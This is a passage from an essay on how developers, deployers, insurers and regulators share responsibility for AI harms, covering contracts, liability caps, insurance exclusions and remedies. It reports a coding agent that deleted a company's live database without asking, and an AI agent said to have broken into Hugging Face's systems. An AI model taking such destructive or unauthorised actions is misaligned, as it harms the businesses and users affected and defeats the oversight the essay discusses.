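The case of PocketOS, the car rental software company whose coding agent deleted its live database, shows why scoring these factors is useful. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous, and the scores are multiplied. An agent that works unsupervised with a token that can delete live data scores 27. Without the token, the same agent might do only minor damage that is easy to undo, for a score of 3.

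However, a small company may not know that a token gives so much access. The application builder can protect the company by requiring the agent, by default, to ask before it deletes anything. The customer could relax this requirement for a test system that contains no real data. The developer can also train the model to stop when it finds an unexpected credential, but the developer can't know which of a customer's tokens are dangerous.

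The deployer's freedom should also depend on who would be harmed. PocketOS had strong reason to protect its own database. A company whose agent can send thousands of requests to other people's servers has less reason to be careful, so the developer should set firmer limits on that kind of action. Most of the acts that Anthropic forbids in every tier of its cyber programme are of this kind.

Organisations that use the most autonomous agents also need a way to stop them. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes guidance from February 2026 that calls for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions. The builder has to provide these controls, but the organisation needs someone on duty who is allowed to use them.

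### Publishing the weights

A developer can let deployers make safety decisions within limits it sets, but not after it publishes the model's weights, because deployers can then remove those limits. It has to decide whether to publish the weights using what it can learn beforehand. Srikumar and her co-authors, writing for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, suggest that the developer could first offer the model through an interface, watch for new dangers, and publish the weights later.

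Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the developer is to discover a dangerous ability during it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden ability that would cause $500 million of harm after an open release, an expected harm of $50 million. Six months of restricted access would cost users $20 million in delayed benefits. If the developer has a 60% chance of finding such an ability in that time, the delay prevents $30 million of expected harm and is worth the cost. If the chance is only 30%, the delay prevents $15 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs users.

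Ordinary use through an interface may reveal little, since it shows how people use the model with its safeguards in place. Srikumar and colleagues describe a test in which the developer fine-tunes its own model to behave as badly as possible. This is much closer to what an attacker would do with the weights, and it doesn't require a six-month wait.

Only the developer can run most of these tests before release, so it knows the most about the model. But it gains when an open model is popular and bears little of the harm the model does to others. For the most capable models, a government should therefore set the limits, perhaps as a maximum score on specified dangerous tasks after hostile fine-tuning, and let the developer decide whether to release the weights of models that fall below them. A limit in one country will achieve less if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models. A model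 that is no more dangerous than those already available needs no such limit, and hospitals and software firms benefit from weights that nobody can withdraw.

### Where published guidance agrees, and where everyone gets the task

American guidance has moved towards a similar division over the past few years, though it leaves more tasks shared. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recognised that developers have knowledge that others lack and that deployers control the context. It called for developers to pass on information about intended uses and for deployers to report back on changes and actual effects. But it left the division of responsibility to be worked out "elsewhere".

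UC Berkeley's 2025 *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* goes further by assigning developers the tests that require direct access to the training data or the model. Deployers have to establish the context of use and ask for any information they lack. Firms that substantially fine-tune a model should consider following the profile's guidance for developers as well. This division is consistent with the table of twelve decisions.

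The difficulty arises because the profile words its general rule the same way for developers and deployers, so several firms can qualify for the same task. A better rule would require every firm with enough information or capability to help, and the firm with substantially more than the others to lead. The profile's rule also doesn't account for firms' interests, so a firm could qualify to lead on a risk from which it profits.

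Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) takes account of who can act after a model's release. It spreads responsibility for open models across several kinds of firm. For the most advanced models offered through an interface, it gives the developer many responsibilities, including running safety evaluations, having outside testers attack the model and protecting it from theft. It also calls for renewed oversight when an update significantly expands what a model can do.

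Srikumar and colleagues name primary and secondary actors for 15 safety measures on open models. Eight of the ten preventive measures have a single primary actor, usually the developer, while all five measures for detecting and responding to problems have at least two. Incident reporting has three primary actors (developers, hosts and application builders), and firms that adapt models are secondary actors. Srikumar and colleagues also warn of "responsibility falling through the cracks".

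When firms share a task, it can go undone even if every firm wants somebody to do it. Suppose a firm will lose $50,000 if nobody reports a fault, and reporting it costs $10,000. A firm with sole responsibility will report it. If three firms each face the same loss and cost and can't see what the others are doing, each may gamble that another will report it. In the equilibrium where all three use the same strategy, nobody reports the fault about 9% of the time. With four firms, the figure is about 12%.

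Contracts can reduce this problem by naming one firm to lead on each shared task and another to step in after a deadline. For a dropped "null", the contract could require the hospital to tell the software firm within a day, and give the software firm a week to establish whether its prompt or the model was at fault. If the software firm gave no answer in that time, the hospital would take the case directly to the developer.

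## Risks that neither party owns

A risk is unowned when somebody could reduce it at reasonable cost but no party has both the means and the incentive to do so. A contract can make one firm responsible for a fault, but that firm may still find it cheaper to do nothing.

### An invented example

Suppose a model update makes the medical-notes product leave drug allergies out of some discharge letters. The expected harm to patients is $100,000. The developer could catch the fault before release for $30,000, and the software firm could catch it for $20,000 by running old notes through the new model. Patients will recover only 30% of their losses, because some never connect their reaction with the omission and others can't afford to sue. Courts make each firm pay half of that 30%.

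| | Developer | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of catching the fault | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected payment if nobody catches it | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Gain from catching it | −$15,000 | −$5,000 |

Neither firm acts, although the software firm's test would save $80,000 overall.

The software firm would spend $20,000 on the test if it had to bear more than 20% of the $100,000 loss. Even if patients still recovered only 30% of their losses, the firm would run the test if it had to pay all of that 30% itself. Splitting the 30% equally would leave each firm paying $15,000, which is too little to make either one run the test.

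Now suppose that the software firm bears the full loss but can't find out when the developer updates the model. The update could come in any month of the year and does all its harm in that month. A test in any one month has a one-in-twelve chance of catching the fault, so the firm would spend $20,000 to prevent about $8,300 of expected harm, and it doesn't run the test. The developer knows the date but bears none of the loss. Neither party owns the risk again, but this time the developer could fix that by emailing the firm the date.

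### Faults that are hard to find or trace

Sometimes neither firm's product is faulty by itself. Suppose the old model mentioned allergies in the body of the summary, but the new one lists them under a separate heading that the software firm's letter template discards. The developer's tests find nothing wrong because the model reports every allergy, and the template passed its tests with the old model. Reed and colleagues warn that a risk created by the interaction of several suppliers' technologies may not appear until a customer uses the whole system. They add that suppliers probably keep much of what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons.

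The deletion of PocketOS's database is a real case of this kind. It is normal to have a cloud token that permits deletion, and a model that fixes problems without asking can be helpful in a test system. The combination was dangerous, and PocketOS was probably the only firm that could have noticed it.

Victims may also be unable to establish who caused the harm. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Gregory Allen, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the intruder was its own AI. If OpenAI had kept quiet, a smaller victim might never have learned whom to sue. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions, but it had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI, which had not agreed when Allen's paper came out in September.

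A patient whose medical letter omits an allergy faces a more ordinary version of this problem. The model, the template or the doctor could have removed the allergy, and the records that would show which one did belong to firms the patient has never dealt with.

### What developers' contracts leave with the customer

Standard contracts divide much of the loss between firms before any court does. Mack observes in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that AI vendors set the terms for risk and accountability ahead of formal regulation, often in their own interest. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. OpenAI's 2026 terms keep the 12-month limit, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

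| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a customer can usually recover | 12 months' fees, with nothing for lost data or profits | 12 months' fees, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Who checks the output | The customer, which also decides where a person should review it | The customer |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
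| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Those about its data, or about uses that break Anthropic's rules | Those about its application or data, or about uses that break the agreement |

Even the protection against intellectual property claims has a gap. Anthropic does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining its services or their output with other firms' technology, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have a similar exclusion. The gap is large because application builders routinely combine technologies from different firms.

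The last row of the table matters more to a medical software firm. Suppose a patient sued OpenAI over an omitted allergy and won $300,000. Under the 2025 agreement, the software firm would have to cover the full sum, because the claim concerned its application and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities. If the software firm claimed against OpenAI for the same fault, it could normally recover at most a year's fees. The patient never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't limit what the patient can claim from either firm. But if the software firm can pay the indemnity, OpenAI may not bear the cost in the end.

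The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to notify customers of an update only if it "materially reduces" the services' functionality. An update that makes a model write shorter summaries probably wouldn't meet that test. OpenAI announces when it will retire a model, but an announcement is weaker protection than a contractual duty. Under OpenAI's current service terms, its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating patients, and customers are responsible for what their agents do on their behalf.

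A developer may still have an incentive to be careful when each customer's claim is capped. If a thousand customers each pay $10,000 a year and the same fault harms them all, the developer could owe $10 million, far more than the $30,000 test would cost. But Anthropic's terms require arbitration and bar customers from joining a class action. A customer that would have to spend $15,000 on arbitration to recover $10,000 won't bring a claim.

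Allen thinks developers have a fair reason for these terms, since they can't yet price their own risks and can hardly take on their customers' as well. He reports that even large customers accept terms they would refuse from other vendors, because only a few frontier developers exist. A liability cap can be useful if it leaves the loss with a deployer that could prevent it more cheaply, as the software firm could in the invented example. The cap does harm when the deployer can't detect the fault or can't pay for the loss.

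### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) implies that a deployer will ignore the part of any possible loss that exceeds its assets. Suppose the $100,000 of expected harm in the invented example is a 10% chance of a $1 million loss, and the software firm is worth $150,000. Even if the law makes the firm liable for the whole loss, it expects to pay only $15,000, so it skips the $20,000 test. The test would be worthwhile to the firm only if its assets exceeded $200,000.

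Negligence law can do better here than strict liability. Suppose the test only halves the chance of harm, from 10% to 5%. It is still worth doing because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, testing saves the firm 5% of its assets, so the firm has a reason to test only if its assets exceed $400,000. Under negligence, a firm that runs the test owes nothing, so testing saves it 10% of its assets, and it has a reason to test if its assets exceed $200,000. This advantage disappears if patients can't prove that the firm skipped the test.

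Shavell also found that such firms have too little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for the $1 million loss would be $100,000, but this firm expects to lose only $15,000 without insurance.

Character.AI shows how quickly a firm's assets can shrink. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company, once valued at over $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of the old valuation. People with claims against the company may have to share the proceeds with other creditors.

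The case is an imperfect example of a deployer with little money, because Character.AI trained its own models as well as running the app, and later used other firms' models too. Its bankruptcy also doesn't establish that it took less care because it expected not to pay. But a court that looked at its valuation when the harm occurred would have greatly overestimated what it could pay a few years later. A richer defendant can matter a great deal in such a case, and the mother in *Garcia* had also sued Google.

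### Developers abroad and losses too small to sue over

Some developers have plenty of money but are beyond the reach of foreign regulators and claimants. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order concerned DeepSeek's chat service and didn't affect the open weights it had published the same month, which anyone could still download and run. An Italian patient harmed by a product built on those weights would have even less power over DeepSeek than the authority did. DeepSeek charged nothing for the weights, so a liability cap based on fees would be zero.

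A loss can also be too small for any one victim to pursue. The Air Canada passenger went to a tribunal over C$812, but few people would do so over $50, even if the same error had cost 10,000 people $50 each. Other losses have no obvious monetary value. Some of the wrong answers in the October 2026 test of voting information could have caused people to lose their vote. Those voters would have a real grievance, but probably not enough damages for a lawyer to take the case.

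This makes records of claims a poor measure of harm. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. Deployers may be causing little harm, or people may not be tracing the harm to them.

### What insurers now exclude

Insurance could deal with the problem of poor deployers, because the insurer pays when the firm can't. In the United States, however, many insurers are preparing to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, made three exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

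| Exclusion | Cover that it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, under a general liability policy |
| CG 40 48 | Only harms such as defamation, under the same policy |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage caused by a firm's products or finished work |

The third could leave the maker of an AI scribe without cover for an injured patient.

More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to Allen. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. An approved exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to a policy. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own, and an insurance lawyer told Jergler that nobody will know how widely insurers are using them until policies come up for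 renewal. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers hadn't checked their policies.

The wording of these exclusions matters as much as their number. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital could lose its cover because a patient's lawyer alleged that AI had written a letter, even if a doctor had typed every word. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

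Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, so insurers and customers may dispute claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Timing can also cause disputes, because many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. When one company buys another, it usually arranges one policy for conduct before the sale and another for conduct after it. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), a lawyer warns that a claim about conduct both before and after the sale can be left uncovered by either policy. For example, if an AI scribe left allergies out of patients' notes for six months and its maker was sold in the third month, the new owner could be left without cover from either policy.

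In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate policy. Cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. That count exaggerates the gap because it includes combinations no one would expect to be covered, such as an injury under a theft policy. Injuries were among the risks that firms could still insure, although the comparison came out before the ISO exclusions took effect.

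Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI risks. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million, which would be ample for most medical software firms. But AXA XL's extension to its cyber policies covers only firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, not users of services such as ChatGPT, so a hospital that buys a finished AI scribe might not qualify.

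Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one model can fail for all their customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 software firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its annual payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If they all come from a fault in one shared model, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The same premium covers the average loss in both cases, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much money in reserve in the second.

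Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect fears about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Allen quotes them and accepts that existing policies already pay some claims. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right in the long run, since insurers excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies before selling separate cover for them. But that market took about 20 years to mature, and a hospital buying an AI scribe today can't be sure whether its insurer would pay.

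### Five remedies

No single remedy deals with all these causes.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | A bankrupt deployer with a solvent developer; disputes over shares | Harm that victims can't trace; developers abroad |
| Compulsory insurance | Deployers too poor to pay | Firms that victims rarely sue |
| Shared incident reporting | Faults that arise from combinations; harm spread over many people | Firms with nothing to lose |
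| Update notices | Deployers that can't see changes to the model | Deployers with no reason to test |
| A named owner for each interface | Tests that each firm leaves to the other | An owner too poor to pay |

With joint and several liability, a patient can collect full damages from the developer if the software firm is bankrupt. In the invented example, the developer's expected payment would then rise from $15,000 to $30,000, which only just matches the cost of its test. The rule doesn't reduce the 70% of losses that patients never recover, or stop a developer from using an indemnity to pass its payment back to a solvent customer. The rule's main drawback is that a careful firm may have to pay for a careless one that has no money. A developer might respond by refusing to supply small medical firms, including careful ones.

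Compulsory insurance works well in Shavell's problem, where a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes. If the software firm worth $150,000 is liable for the whole $1 million loss, its insurer expects to pay $100,000 and would cut the premium by more than $20,000 in return for the $20,000 test. But insurance only helps a firm pay what it owes, without increasing the amount. If victims' difficulties in court keep the firm's expected payments at $15,000, neither the firm nor its insurer has a reason to pay for the test.

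It is less clear that insurers would check their customers' safety carefully. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that they have a financial incentive to do so, and cites car insurers, which offer safety training and monitor driving. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers require good risk management instead of excluding AI. But Allen cites a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price, rarely enforced their security requirements and arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. AI insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses a model. Allen proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify this use, an idea from Fathom, the non-profit that paid for his paper. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and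 pay their own verifiers, much as issuers of securities chose their rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

The main drawback of compulsory insurance is that it shuts out any firm that can't get cover. If insurers exclude AI, that means every firm too small to insure itself. Compulsory insurance also can't solve the problem of many losses occurring at once, one of the remaining gaps listed in the memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*. Allen therefore proposes a government backstop modelled on American nuclear insurance. A July 2026 report from AIUC and others sketches three layers, with roughly $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, then the government. The public would pay for the largest losses, so firms would have less reason to prevent them.

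Shared incident reporting can uncover faults that no single firm would recognise. If ten software firms each see two missing allergies, each may blame its own template, but the twenty reports together suggest that the fault is in the model. Pilots and air traffic controllers have had such a system since 1976. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, removes names from the reports, and receives tens of thousands a year, partly because reporting gives some protection from enforcement. Allen recommends an AI version at the US standards agency NIST, with compulsory reports for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. He would also protect reports from disclosure in lawsuits. That protection is the main drawback, because a patient who can't prove where an error came from may need the reports as evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the reports but let courts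 order firms to hand over the underlying records.

Update notices are cheap to send. If the software firm in the example bears the full loss, a notice lets it run one $20,000 test at the right time instead of twelve. If the firm expects to pay only 15% of the harm, it will not test even with a notice. The main cost of a notice is the testing that follows. If 1,000 customers each spend $20,000 on testing after an update, they spend $20 million looking for a fault that the developer might have found for $30,000. A notice should therefore describe the changes in enough detail for customers to limit their tests, and the developer should run the tests that would be the same for every customer.

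An interface is a point where one firm's system passes information to another's, such as where the model's summary enters the letter template. Naming an owner for each interface settles who tests the combination after either side changes. The software firm is the natural owner of the interface between the model and the template, and the hospital could own the one between the product and its patient records. The owner needs notice of changes, access to both versions and the right to delay a switch. It also needs enough money at stake, which the contract in the invented example could ensure by making the software firm pay the whole 30% that patients recover.

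The main difficulty is negotiation, because thousands of customers can't each agree a separate list of interface owners with the developer. Standard terms would require less negotiation, but developers write them and could name the customer as owner of every interface without giving it the notice or access it needs. Regulators could prevent this by making such a clause valid only if the developer provides both. With open weights, there may be no developer to negotiate with, so the firm that chose the model has to own the interface and should save the weights it tested.
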